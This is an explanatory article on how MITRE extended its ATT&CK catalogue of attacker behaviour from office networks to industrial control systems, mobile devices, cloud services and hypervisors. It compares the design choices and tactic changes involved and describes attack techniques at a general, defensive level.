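# Extending ATT&amp;CK to industrial control systems, mobile devices and cloud services

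## What ATT&CK records and what it was built for

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems and work their way through them. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began the catalogue in 2013 to describe attacks on office networks of Windows computers. Security teams use it to report incidents in common terms, plan test attacks and look for gaps in their defences.

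From 2017 onwards, MITRE extended ATT&CK to mobile phones, cloud services and industrial control systems (ICS), the computers and devices that monitor and run a physical process such as power distribution or sewage treatment. For each extension, MITRE had to decide how much to keep of a scheme drawn from office networks. Some of the attackers' goals changed with the technology, some of their methods needed new wording, and very few attacks had been recorded for some equipment. Security researchers faced similar difficulties when they set out to build such a catalogue for machine learning systems.

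MITRE's *Get Started* lists three ATT&CK domains: Enterprise, Mobile and ICS. A domain is a technology ecosystem with its own ATT&CK model. A platform is a system within a domain, such as Windows or Android. Cloud services are platforms within Enterprise. Every extension of ATT&CK to a new technology involves choosing whether to make that technology a platform or a domain.

### One Windows example

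An attacker who has taken over a Windows office computer can lose access when the computer restarts or its owner changes the password. MITRE groups the ways of keeping access through such interruptions under Persistence. Persistence is a *tactic*, a short-term goal of the attacker. Other tactics include stealing passwords, exploring the network and carrying data out of it. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not involve all of them.

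Attackers can persist by misusing the computer's own scheduler. Every major operating system can start programs at set times, which administrators use for backups and updates. An attacker who adds a job to the schedule can make a malicious program start again every day or at every restart. A *technique* is a way of reaching a tactic's goal, and MITRE's entry for this one is *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017). The ATT&CK website lists techniques in a table, the *matrix*, with a column for each tactic. Scheduled Task/Job appears in more than one column because a scheduled program can also run with the permissions of a more powerful account, and gaining such permissions is a separate goal.

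Linux, macOS and some network equipment have schedulers too, and the details differ. MITRE therefore divides many techniques into *sub-techniques*, which are more specific forms of the same behaviour. The Windows Task Scheduler has its own sub-technique in MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019).

Most of that entry is a long list of *procedure examples*, which are cited cases of a named group, campaign or piece of software using the technique. One example covers APT29's intrusions through the software company SolarWinds, which came to light in 2020. The US government attributes APT29 to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers altered an existing, legitimate task to run their tools, then restored it. They also created a task that restarted one of their malicious programs whenever the machine booted.

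A sub-technique is a category, whereas a procedure is something a particular attacker did, often combining several techniques. MITRE files each procedure under a technique or one of its sub-techniques, never both, and picks the most specific level that the incident report supports. Well over a hundred procedures are under the Windows sub-technique, but only two are under the parent technique. One of those two describes scheduled tasks that attackers set on FortiGate firewalls during destructive attacks in Poland in 2025.

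In the entry, MITRE also recommends that only authorised administrators be able to create tasks on remote machines, and that tasks run under an ordinary user's account instead of the built-in Windows account that has full control of the machine. To detect the technique, it suggests watching for new or changed tasks and for the programs they run.

### The exercises at Fort Meade

ATT&CK came out of a project in which MITRE's staff attacked part of MITRE's own network. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, trace it to the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX). FMX began in 2010 and gave researchers a live section of the corporate network to test ways of detecting intruders. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in and asked how soon the defenders would notice. A red team, people with permission to attack a system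 to test its defences, imitated real attackers. A blue team of defenders hunted for the red team in data from sensors on the machines.

In the Help Net Security interview *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, Adam Pennington, who leads the project, described a 2013 exercise in which observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers. When they asked it to change, they found that they had no common vocabulary to explain what they wanted. The organisers then took scenarios from honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do to them, and the exercise ended with a basic Excel spreadsheet. In MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*, Pennington credits his officemate Blake Strom with spotting that the red and blue teams had no way to talk to each other.

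The first ATT&CK model dates from September 2013. The red team used it to write scenarios and the blue team used it to measure its progress, so it had to make sense to both. MITRE released it to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By April 2018 the Enterprise model had 219 techniques and covered macOS and Linux as well as Windows. Some techniques had become very broad while others were very narrow, so in 2020 MITRE introduced sub-techniques to make the level of detail more consistent. The ICS matrix had no sub-techniques until the April 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

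This origin shaped the catalogue for years. It covered only what attackers did once they were inside, and its tactics mostly described the steps of stealing information. Strom and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 revision of the design paper that those tactics left out attacks meant to disrupt or destroy. In 2019, MITRE added the Impact tactic to cover them, only a year before it published a matrix for industrial plants, where disruption is one of the main fears.

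### Three design principles

Strom and colleagues name three ideas behind the catalogue: it is written from the attacker's perspective, is based on observed use, and describes behaviour at a middle level of abstraction.

Taking the attacker's perspective means sorting events by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Many other security models start from what the defender wants to protect, or score software flaws by severity. An analyst working only from alerts often knows little about what caused them or how they relate to each other. A new scheduled task, for instance, is an everyday event on a Windows network, but an analyst who recognises it as a possible means of persistence has a reason to ask how the attacker got in and what the task keeps running.

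MITRE decides what to include in ATT&amp;CK by whether attackers have been observed using it. This test is meant to keep out attacks that are possible in theory but unlikely to be tried because they are too difficult or achieve too little. MITRE draws mainly on public incident reports, especially those involving well-resourced groups that stay in a network for a long time, and does not base entries on leaked or classified material. It also includes methods that researchers have published and red teams use, since attackers tend to adopt these, and it has grades of evidence for behaviour that has not appeared in a public incident.

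A catalogue built this way reflects what gets reported, and Strom and colleagues write that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. In the October 2026 release, MITRE counted far more entries in Enterprise (178 groups and 842 pieces of software) than in Mobile (20 groups and 128 pieces of software) or ICS (14 groups and 25 pieces of software). Plants may suffer fewer attacks than offices, or their operators may report fewer of them, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

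Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK at a middle level of abstraction, between Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and databases of malicious software. The Cyber Kill Chain divides an intrusion into ordered phases, which helps explain how an attack unfolds but is too general to identify the individual actions a defender might look for. The databases contain many specific items but little about who uses them or why. At ATT&CK's level, a defender can match an attacker's action with the data that would reveal it and the measures that might stop it.

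Strom and colleagues use two candidate techniques to show where that level lies. They gave Process Injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code inside a program that is already running, its own entry because many groups use it, it differs from related methods, and defenders need live monitoring of running programs to catch it. They treat SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands to a database through a badly written web page, as a detail of a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application. Attackers have used SQL injection, but its many variants look much alike to a defender and have the same remedy, better-written software. Strom and colleagues call the process as much an art as a science, and both decisions depended partly on whether a separate entry would help the people who use the catalogue.

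Not every action listed in ATT&CK warrants an alert. Attackers run ipconfig, a standard Windows command, to learn about the network they have entered, but support staff also run it to fix connections. Strom and colleagues suggest that logging its use may be enough. They warn against treating the matrix as a checklist and consider it unrealistic for any organisation to cover every technique.

### How a plant, a phone and a cloud account differ from an office

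Conditions in FMX were like those of an ordinary office network. The red team could reach desktops and servers, the attackers it imitated mostly wanted information, and the defenders controlled the machines and could put sensors on them.

Industrial plants also have ordinary computers, and attackers may enter through them. Google Cloud warns plant operators against dropping the Enterprise matrix in favour of the ICS one, because Enterprise techniques apply to most of a plant's computing equipment. Deeper in the network, an attacker can reach controllers, the industrial computers that read sensors and drive equipment such as pumps and breakers. Some attackers can also reach safety systems, separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it leaves its limits. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) says that engineers designed industrial control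 systems for isolated networks, without built-in security, and that commercial products and ordinary network protocols came later. The attacker may want to stop a service, damage equipment or hurt people. When MITRE (2020) announced the ICS matrix, it cited the power cuts that attackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and a man in Australia who used a laptop and a radio transmitter to make pumping stations fail, spilling more than 200,000 gallons of raw sewage. Many controllers cannot run the monitoring software that defenders install on desktops, but MITRE lists other data that defenders can use, including device alarms and live process readings. Attackers still seek persistence, which MITRE describes here in terms of altered firmware and programs loaded onto devices. They also still use techniques familiar from office networks. The procedure examples for the Windows scheduler include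 a 2022 attack on Ukraine's power supply, in which the attackers used scheduled tasks to start data-wiping software at a chosen time.

A phone travels with its owner and is connected much of the time to networks that the owner's employer does not run. An attacker can reach it through a malicious app or through its connection to a network or service provider. Strom and colleagues identify the second route as a difference between attacks on mobile devices and those on office computers. Attackers may intercept that connection or force it to use a weaker standard. Once on the device, their goals are much the same as on a desktop, although a phone can also give them its owner's location and access to a microphone and camera. Defenders can see less on a phone than on a desktop. Android and iOS isolate apps from one another for security, which also prevents a security app from inspecting other apps.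 Defenders therefore rely on indirect signs, such as the permissions an app requests and changes to the phone's settings. In October 2026 MITRE revised its guidance on detecting mobile techniques to account for these limits.

An attacker who targets a cloud account may have no machine on the victim's premises to break into. Customers create, change and delete cloud resources and accounts through the provider's cloud management interface, which anyone with the right credentials can usually reach over the internet. Attackers want the data stored there, or the computing power, which they can use at the customer's expense. They can keep their access without a malicious program. The methods MITRE lists include adding credentials to an account, giving it more permissions and creating new accounts, and an attacker with enough permissions can reset other administrators' passwords. The provider controls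 the underlying hardware, so the customer relies heavily on the activity records the provider makes available. Those records show logins and changes to settings, most of them legitimate. Strom and colleagues note that the use of a valid account, in the cloud or elsewhere, rarely justifies an alert without further context.

### Dates of the extensions

In 2017, MITRE expanded its Windows model to macOS and Linux, creating ATT&CK for Enterprise, and released the first extension beyond office computers. It released the ICS matrix on 7 January 2020, after more than 100 people from 39 organisations had reviewed, commented on or contributed to it.

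| Year | Extension | Place in ATT&CK | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mobile | Separate domain | Android and iOS devices |
| 2019 | Cloud | Platforms within Enterprise | Rented computers and storage, online software, identity services |
| 2020 | ICS | Separate domain | Controllers, operators' screens, safety systems and other plant equipment |
| 2021 | Containers | Platform within Enterprise | Isolated packages of software that share one operating system, and the tools that manage them |

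## Deciding whether a technology needs its own matrix

When people want ATT&CK to cover a new technology, MITRE can create a domain for it, add a platform to an existing domain, or leave the work to a separate catalogue that uses ATT&CK's method but not its name. A domain has its own tactics and techniques, which MITRE can word to suit the technology. A platform can also have its own matrix on the ATT&CK website, so the presence of a matrix doesn't show which option MITRE chose. The matrix for network equipment, for example, uses the Enterprise tactics and a selection of Enterprise techniques.

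### Constraints on the attacker

Strom and colleagues define a domain as an ecosystem with a set of constraints that an attacker must get around or take advantage of to reach certain objectives. A platform is the system the attacker is operating in. Windows and Linux are platforms of one domain because, although their commands and log files differ, an intruder in an office network meets much the same obstacles on both and may move from one to the other.

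The definition gives no measure of how different the constraints have to be. Industrial control systems are the easiest case. *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK for ICS*, by Dragos, a security company that helped develop the matrix, explains that the technology works differently from office technology, so attackers need a different approach to affect it. Operators run physical equipment through specialised applications and protocols, which attackers exploit to reach that equipment. Dragos notes that electricity, oil and gas, and manufacturing also differ from one another. MITRE nevertheless built one domain intended to work equally well across industries.

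The platform category suited industrial plants poorly. According to Power Magazine, Enterprise techniques list platforms such as Windows, while ICS techniques list *assets* such as engineering workstations, operators' screens and the databases that store process readings. MITRE at first kept assets in the platform field and later separated them. An asset is a whole device, including its hardware, architecture and purpose, and it may run a familiar operating system. The October 2026 release has 18 assets.

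Strom and colleagues' definition suits Mobile, though they do not argue the case themselves, because app isolation constrains attackers and the mobile network gives them another way in. Attackers' goals on mobile devices resemble those on desktops much more than their goals in industrial plants do, so the case for a separate domain rests mostly on the constraints. MITRE has since brought Mobile closer to Enterprise. In October 2018, it reduced Mobile's separate matrix for gaining access to a device to a single Initial Access tactic, as in Enterprise.

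### Who built the ICS matrix

MITRE started work on the ICS matrix in 2017, according to Dragos. Airbus recounts that Otis Alexander, a MITRE engineer specialising in ICS security, first previewed it at an industry conference in January 2019, a year before its release. According to MITRE, the 39 organisations that took part before the launch included security companies, makers of industrial products, national laboratories, universities, government agencies and industry groups that share threat information.

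One contributor, the ICS security specialist Marina Krotofil, praised the work but thought it incomplete. In The Daily Swig's *First steps in developing critical infrastructure defense methodology*, Krotofil said that most of the techniques concerned computers and messages, such as blocking a command or loading a program onto a controller. To cause physical damage, an attacker has to combine these with actions that affect the control of the process or the equipment, for instance by wearing the equipment out. Krotofil said researchers had not yet gathered enough systematic knowledge to catalogue those actions. The first version therefore gave the least coverage to the physical process, which is the main reason for giving ICS its own domain.

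### Cloud as an extension of the company network

After consulting prospective users, MITRE put cloud techniques in the Enterprise domain "instead of creating a separate model". In the notes to the October 2019 release, it reports that most of the people and organisations it talked to considered the cloud an extension of an enterprise network, but it does not say how many it consulted. The constraints on attackers alone could have justified a separate domain, since an attacker in the cloud may need only the provider's management interface.

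Including cloud services in the Enterprise domain makes practical sense. Many companies use the same accounts for office computers and online services, so an intruder who steals a password in one place may use it in the other. With one domain, an analyst can record the whole intrusion in one matrix. However, MITRE had to widen its definition of Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one system to another, to include access to cloud services. It also kept a separate view of the cloud techniques for people who need only those.

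The 2019 release added or updated 36 techniques and introduced six cloud platforms. Five were named after products, three of them for the rented infrastructure of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the sixth covered online software in general. MITRE's *Archived Changelog* records that the April 2021 release, which also added containers, replaced the three infrastructure platforms with a single one, infrastructure as a service. In October 2024 MITRE replaced the remaining product names, Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace, with platforms defined by function, such as identity providers. A poor choice of platform is therefore fairly easy to correct, although analysts who have labelled their own reports with the old names have to update them.

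### Catalogues outside ATT&CK

Strom and colleagues reserve the ATT&CK name for models based on attacks by real adversaries in computer networks and related technology. They describe two cases in which a model built with the whole method would still not count as ATT&CK.

There may be little or no information about real attacks on a technology, either because nobody collects and publishes it or because attackers are not active there. Strom and colleagues suggest building automation, which includes the systems that run heating and ventilation, as a possible example. Much of a catalogue for it might have to come from theory or red teams. Building automation has much in common with the equipment in the ICS matrix, so the obstacle is a lack of evidence rather than the technology, and it could disappear if enough incidents came to light.

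The other case is a subject outside computer networks. The Credibility Coalition's AMITT project used ATT&CK's method to describe misinformation and influence campaigns. Such campaigns are documented, so a model like AMITT can meet ATT&CK's standard of evidence, but more reports would not make it part of ATT&CK because its subject is different. Strom and colleagues call both kinds of catalogue valid and potentially useful. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is also separate from ATT&CK.

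The criteria for a new matrix set no minimum number of incidents, and MITRE has included technologies with few. It built the cloud techniques almost entirely from ideas from the community, and acknowledged that the lack of public incident reports had made the work difficult. The ICS matrix drew on a small number of well-documented attacks. How many incidents are enough is a matter of judgement, and demand may affect the decision. MITRE says that it changed its priorities in 2019 because of "overwhelming demand" for cloud coverage.

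### What separation costs

Attackers move between domains. In a plant, they often reach the controllers through ordinary workstations and servers that run operators' screens or load programs onto controllers. Kapellmann Zafra, Lunden and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of a Gestalt Visualization*, a joint article by the security company Mandiant and MITRE, call these machines *intermediary systems*. Most run Windows or Linux. The ICS matrix covers the industrial software on them and the resources it uses, while the Enterprise matrix covers the operating system underneath. An attacker who has taken over the whole machine controls both, so an analyst has to use two matrices for one machine.

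The division also affects how well-known attacks are recorded. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and Industroyer, which attackers used against Ukraine's power grid, both operated in industrial networks but also used methods familiar from office networks. MITRE created Enterprise entries for the two programs only in October 2021, so that defenders could see their behaviour in both matrices, according to Industrial Cyber's *MITRE ATT&CK v10 comes with new techniques, groups, software for enterprises*. Similarly, the Mobile and Enterprise teams had to work together on an entry for LightSpy, spyware that runs on Android, iOS and macOS.

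Some techniques appear in two matrices. Valid Accounts, the use of a genuine login, is in both Enterprise and ICS. Power Magazine points out that the ICS version has examples and countermeasures specific to industrial systems, but MITRE has to maintain both entries. Equipment can also appear in both matrices. The Network Devices platform in Enterprise includes switches, and Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects* reports that MITRE added firewalls and switches to the ICS assets in October 2025.

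Separate domains also develop at different speeds. Strom and colleagues hoped that sub-techniques would make it easier to add domains whose techniques overlap with existing ones. MITRE introduced them in Enterprise in July 2020, replacing 266 techniques with 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques. Mobile had a trial version in April 2022, and ICS had none until April 2026. For almost six years, anyone comparing an office intrusion with an attack on an industrial plant had to work with entries at different levels of detail.

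Some of this separation was deliberate. MITRE launched the ICS matrix on its own wiki so that it could develop the matrix at a pace suited to an unfamiliar domain, Alexander told The Daily Swig. He expected to integrate the matrix into the main site as it matured. On 27 October 2020, MITRE added ICS to ATT&CK's machine-readable data. Security tools can read this data because it uses STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information. The ICS content moved to the main ATT&CK website on 25 April 2022, according to MITRE's release notes, more than two years after the matrix launched.

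### What merging costs

Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues combined the Enterprise and ICS matrices into a hybrid, which adds the tactics and techniques found only in ICS to the Enterprise table and merges the entries that overlap. They kept separate Impact columns because the word means harm to computers and data in Enterprise but harm to the running of the plant in ICS. A single column would have hidden the fact that one kind of harm can cause the other. For example, an attacker who encrypts the files on a workstation may leave the plant's operators unable to see what the process is doing.

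They also considered cutting Enterprise down to the techniques that could affect a plant's intermediary systems. Of the 184 techniques Enterprise then had, 176 applied to Windows and 137 to Linux. Most intermediary systems run one of the two, so the cuts would have been small. Cloud techniques looked easier to remove, but some plants already used cloud services for business applications and data storage.

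Size is therefore one disadvantage of merging. *Guarding the Grid* (2024), from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at MITRE, sets out a method for finding the attacks relevant to a network that mixes office and industrial technology. The resulting list, in the Center's *Threat Collection*, has 251 techniques and 441 sub-techniques for a model plant with 21 kinds of asset. The ICS matrix had only 83 techniques and no sub-techniques in MITRE's April 2025 release. Anyone defending a whole plant may need the long list, but an engineer responsible for the controllers would have to search through hundreds of entries about office computers to find the relevant ones.

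Merging matrices can also make it less clear what evidence supports each technique. Mandiant liked the hybrid partly because Enterprise techniques could represent attacks that plants had not yet suffered and so help them prepare. MITRE wanted to include only techniques that attackers had used against the equipment a matrix covers. A reader of a combined table could easily mistake a technique seen only in offices for one seen in plants.

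Keeping ICS separate looks like the better choice on this evidence, as long as someone maintains the links. Analysts can use a hybrid view when they need to follow a whole intrusion, and engineers still have a short matrix written for their equipment. The case for a separate matrix is weaker when a technology shares most of its techniques with an existing domain, because the links would then have to cover nearly every technique.

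MITRE can change its decision about a separate matrix later, but doing so is disruptive. In 2017 it published PRE-ATT&CK, a separate model of how attackers choose and research a target before breaking in. The model belonged to no technology domain because attackers do these things whatever technology the victim uses. In October 2020 MITRE moved the model's content into Enterprise as two new tactics, withdrew every entry in the old model and told users where to find the replacements. It labelled the new techniques with a platform called PRE, which required a looser definition of a platform because PRE is not a system.

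### Questions to ask, and a hard case

MITRE's definitions and past decisions suggest an order for the questions:

1. Do the attacks take place in computer networks or related technology? If not, the result is a separate catalogue, like AMITT.
2. Do public reports describe real attackers targeting the technology? If there are almost none, a separate catalogue can still be useful, but it should make clear which entries come from theory or from red teams.
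3. Do attackers face constraints or pursue objectives that the existing tactics and techniques describe badly? A draft that sorts known attacks into an existing matrix will help to answer this. If much of the important behaviour has no place there, the technology may need a new domain.
4. Do intrusions often cross into an existing domain, and do the same people defend both? If so, there is a strong reason to join that domain, even when the constraints differ somewhat.
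5. Within that domain, does an existing platform already cover the underlying system? If it does, extending that platform's techniques may be enough. If not, add a platform.
6. Where does the new coverage stop, and how should an analyst record an attack that crosses the boundary?

VMware's ESXi is a good test of these questions. It is a *hypervisor*, software that runs directly on a physical server and divides it into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can interfere with every virtual machine on the server, and security software inside those machines may not detect it. One could reasonably argue that this unusual position justifies a virtualisation domain.

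Robertson and Pennington explain why MITRE made ESXi an Enterprise platform in April 2025. Attackers had been using ESXi for ransomware and to keep long-term access to networks, so there was plenty of evidence to draw on. Although the attackers' position was unusual, most of their methods were already in Enterprise, which is a reason not to create a new domain. MITRE adapted 34 existing Enterprise techniques to ESXi and needed only four new ones, including one for finding the virtual machines on a server. ESXi servers also tend to sit in the same company networks as the Windows and Linux machines that Enterprise covers, often under the same administrators.

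MITRE considered a single platform for all hypervisors that run directly on a server, but reports of real attacks were mostly about ESXi. ESXi also has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, whereas Xen relies on Linux and Microsoft's Hyper-V relies on Windows. The Enterprise matrix already had platforms for Linux and Windows, but none that covered ESXi.

Administrators use vCenter Server to manage many ESXi servers at once. MITRE includes techniques involving vCenter only when they directly affect ESXi, such as using vCenter to take over a hypervisor. This boundary resembles the one around industrial software on a Windows workstation, and analysts may find it just as awkward when an attacker controls both sides. MITRE may also rename the ESXi platform. It replaced its first product-named cloud platforms after 18 months, and Robertson and Pennington expect to cover attacks on other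 hypervisors as more attackers target them.

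## Which enterprise tactics were kept, redefined or dropped

A new domain or platform needs a list of tactics, or attackers' goals, and Enterprise already had one. By the security company Tripwire's count, Enterprise had 12 tactics and ICS had 11 when MITRE released the ICS matrix in January 2020. ICS kept nine of Enterprise's 12, dropped three and added two. *From Events to TTPs*, a guide by the security company Forescout, counts three additions only because it compares ICS with an Enterprise list that leaves out Impact, a tactic Enterprise had gained in 2019.

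In the table, "kept" means the extension has the Enterprise tactic with much the same goal, and "redefined" means MITRE changed what the tactic covers. The Enterprise and ICS columns cover January 2020, or slightly earlier, to October 2026. The Cloud column follows a matrix dated somewhere between April 2021 and October 2024, plus one change from April 2026. The Mobile column follows the September 2026 matrix.

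| Tactic | Enterprise | Cloud | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Added 2020 | None | None | None |
| Resource Development | Added 2020 | None | None | None |
| Initial Access | Kept | Kept | Added 2018 | Kept |
| Execution | Kept | Kept | Kept | Redefined |
| Persistence | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Privilege Escalation | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped 2020, restored by 2022 |
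| Defense Evasion | Split in two, 2026 | Split in two, 2026 | Kept | Kept, as Evasion |
| Credential Access | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped 2020, still absent |
| Discovery | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Lateral Movement | Redefined 2019 | Redefined 2019 | Kept | Kept |
| Collection | Kept | Kept | Kept | Redefined |
| Command and Control | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Exfiltration | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped 2020, still absent |
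| Impact | Kept | Kept | Kept | Redefined |
| Inhibit Response Function, Impair Process Control | None | None | None | Added 2020 |
| Network Effects, Remote Service Effects | None | None | Added, later withdrawn | None |

MITRE's October 2026 release has 15 tactics in Enterprise and 12 each in Mobile and ICS. Mobile and ICS share ten tactics, if ICS's Evasion is counted as Defense Evasion. Mobile also has Credential Access and Exfiltration, and ICS has two tactics that concern interference with a physical process.

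### Shared goals, different methods

Most enterprise tactics transfer because they describe things almost any intruder has to do, such as getting in, staying in and finding their way around, whether the target is an accounts department or a pumping station. The methods for doing these things depend much more on the equipment.

The group Dragonfly, which has targeted energy companies among others, used malware called Backdoor.Oldrea, or Havex, to control infected machines remotely. Soon after the ICS launch, Airbus compared the malware's entries in the two matrices and found 12 techniques in Enterprise and ten in ICS. No technique appeared in both, but some of the goals were the same. Both entries included techniques for collecting data, and both included techniques under Discovery. The Enterprise techniques there gathered information about files, active programs, the computer and its user,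 while the ICS techniques looked for control devices and other systems on the plant's network. Airbus's conclusion that Dragonfly used the malware for different goals in each environment is therefore only partly right.

Persistence changes in a similar way. A scheduled task can keep a malicious program running on a Windows computer, but it is of little use on a controller with no such scheduler. In the launch matrix that Forescout reproduces, the Persistence column has six techniques. One is the use of a valid account, which is just as familiar in office networks. Another is Project File Infection, in which the attacker alters the file where engineers keep a controller's program, so that they may load the malicious version themselves. The Initial Access column also mixes familiar techniques with industrial ones. It lists malicious email attachments alongside the compromise of a wireless link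 or of a data historian, the database that stores a plant's process readings.

MITRE also redefined some tactics without renaming them. Execution means running malicious code in Enterprise, but in ICS it also covers the unauthorised manipulation of system functions, parameters and data. An attacker may be able to disrupt a process just by changing a controller's operating mode, which the Enterprise definition would leave out because no new code runs.

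ATT&CK for ICS changes the definition of Collection. Attackers in an office often collect data because they want the data itself. The ICS definition includes gathering "domain knowledge" about the plant to inform the attacker's goal, because an attacker who wants a particular physical effect first has to learn how the process works. A defender who finds someone copying process diagrams should therefore consider whether they are preparing to attack the process itself.

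Cloud is the only other extension in the table missing one of the 12 original tactics. MITRE's matrix for cloud platforms had no column for Command and Control, which covers the ways attackers communicate with systems they have taken over. A plausible reason is that an attacker who creates accounts and machines through the provider's management interface doesn't need a hidden channel to a malicious program, but MITRE doesn't discuss the gap in its release notes for the cloud launch.

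### Lateral Movement without a second machine

An attacker who controls a receptionist's laptop might use it to log in to an office file server and continue the attack from there. A company that keeps its email and documents in an online service has no such server to take over.

MITRE widened Lateral Movement to cloud services because, as it explained in October 2019, people had come to think of web applications as the new perimeter of a company's network. It named two kinds of credential that attackers steal to enter these services, browser cookies and application access tokens. A browser cookie is a small piece of data that lets a website recognise someone who has already logged in. An application access token lets one application use a service on a person's behalf without knowing that person's password. OAuth is a common standard for granting such access.

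Suppose the attacker on the receptionist's laptop copies the cookie for the company's online email. The email service may accept the cookie as proof of an earlier login and open the mailbox without asking for a password. An analyst can now record stealing the cookie as Credential Access, using it to enter the email service as Lateral Movement, and copying the messages as Collection. If Lateral Movement covered only taking over further machines, the second step would have no obvious place, and the record would skip from the laptop to the stolen messages. Similarly, an attacker who finds a token in one cloud service may be able to use it to enter another without touching the office network.

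The wider definition can make it harder to identify the tactic. If the attacker had bought the receptionist's password from a criminal and started with the mailbox, entering it would have been Initial Access. The tactic depends on where the attacker came from, and an analyst who has only the email provider's records may be unable to tell. The old definition had some of this difficulty too, but a newly compromised office server usually shows which machine the connection came from.

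### Why ICS dropped three tactics

The most likely reason the ICS matrix left out Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Exfiltration is that Enterprise already covered them. All three are common in attacks on offices, and attackers who reach a plant through its office network may well use them on the way. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues explain that MITRE designed the ICS matrix to rely on Enterprise for behaviour on a plant's Windows and Linux machines. They do not name the three tactics, so this explanation for the omission is an inference.

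The inference fits what attackers do on such machines. In Airbus's comparison, Backdoor.Oldrea's theft of stored passwords appears only in Enterprise. Tripwire draws a similar boundary using the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels from the physical process up to business management. Tripwire says Enterprise covers the upper levels and ICS covers the lower ones, where equipment monitors and controls the process.

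A further reason applies to Exfiltration. Airbus points out that office security traditionally puts confidentiality first, whereas plant operators care most about keeping the process running correctly. Attackers choose their goals accordingly, so theft matters less in a plant, though it still happens.

### The return of Privilege Escalation

Privilege Escalation is the only dropped tactic that has returned. INCIBE's *ICS matrix, the status of v11*, an article from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it as an addition to the original 11 tactics. Version 11 dates from April 2022, but the tactic probably returned a year earlier. MITRE created one of the tactic's two techniques on 13 April 2021 (*Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, 2021), and its release notes list ICS among the domains updated on 29 April, though they don't mention the tactic itself (MITRE, 2021).

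INCIBE explains that an intruder may be able to explore a network with basic permissions but need higher ones for more ambitious goals. This was already true in January 2020, so it does not explain why MITRE later changed its decision.

If MITRE left Privilege Escalation out of the ICS matrix because Enterprise covered it, Triton was a counterexample from the start. Attackers used this malicious software against a plant's safety system in 2017. According to MITRE's procedure example, it exploited a previously unknown flaw in the safety controller's firmware, the software built into the device, to gain supervisor privileges. This step does not fit well in Enterprise, because a safety controller is not an office computer running Windows or Linux.

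The other example, a set of attack tools called INCONTROLLER, can exploit a flawed driver, a program that lets the operating system work with hardware, much like an ordinary attack on office computers. Because the tools became known only in 2022, they cannot have prompted the tactic's return. Attackers had used Triton more than two years before the ICS launch, so MITRE probably reconsidered old evidence rather than responding to a new kind of attack.

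MITRE defines Privilege Escalation in ICS with the same line it uses in Enterprise, as trying "to gain higher-level permissions". The tactic's second technique, Hooking, had also been in the ICS matrix at launch, under Persistence. In Hooking, an attacker intercepts the calls that programs make to shared functions. INCIBE lists Triton and Stuxnet as examples of its use. MITRE shows two techniques in the restored column, against 14 for Inhibit Response Function, the largest column.

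### Stolen designs and default passwords

The ICS launch matrix has no column for Exfiltration, the Enterprise tactic that covers how data leaves the network. Suppose an attacker copies a plant's designs and sends them to a competitor. The matrix lists the result under Impact, as Theft of Operational Information. It also has Collection techniques for some of the earlier work, such as taking data from information repositories or copying the program from a controller, but it has no tactic for sending the designs out.

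This arrangement works when the designs pass through an ordinary computer on their way out, as they usually will, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to catch the thief. Forescout reports that MITRE described Theft of Operational Information, along with damage to property and loss of productivity, as impossible to detect because these entries describe what an attacker achieves rather than a technical action. Defenders can, however, look for files being transferred out of the network. Anyone who planned monitoring from the ICS matrix alone could record the theft afterwards but would find no techniques for the transfer itself, when it might still be possible to stop the theft.

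In the second case, an attacker logs in to a controller with the password that the manufacturer set. Default Credentials, which was a technique under Lateral Movement at launch, covers this behaviour. The absence of Credential Access doesn't matter here because the attacker has stolen nothing, and default passwords are often in the manual. MITRE later added Hardcoded Credentials, for passwords built into a device or its software, and in April 2026 made both sub-techniques of a new technique, Insecure Credentials.

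The result changes if the plant's engineers have replaced the default password. The attacker might then steal the new one from a workstation, which falls under Credential Access in Enterprise, and log in to the controller with it, which counts as using a valid account in ICS. The analyst needs both matrices to record these two consecutive steps. If attackers began extracting passwords directly from controllers, Enterprise would no longer cover the theft well, and the argument that Triton provides for Privilege Escalation would also apply to Credential Access.

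The two remaining omissions are therefore defensible only if the reader also has the Enterprise matrix at hand. Without it, the reader can't tell whether an ICS report leaves out password theft because the attacker never stole a password or because the ICS matrix has no column for it.

### The 2026 split of Defense Evasion

A tactic that MITRE keeps in every domain can still change in one of them. Defense Evasion used to cover both hiding from defenders and interfering with their tools. On 28 April 2026, MITRE replaced it in Enterprise with Stealth and Defense Impairment. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* explains that Stealth covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour. Defense Impairment covers breaking security tools and processes so that defenders, in MITRE's words, "can't see or trust what's happening".

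The distinction is useful to defenders because it affects what they look for. When an attacker hides, the monitoring still works and someone has to notice an odd event among normal ones. If the attacker has switched the monitoring off, the warning sign may be that a sensor has stopped reporting.

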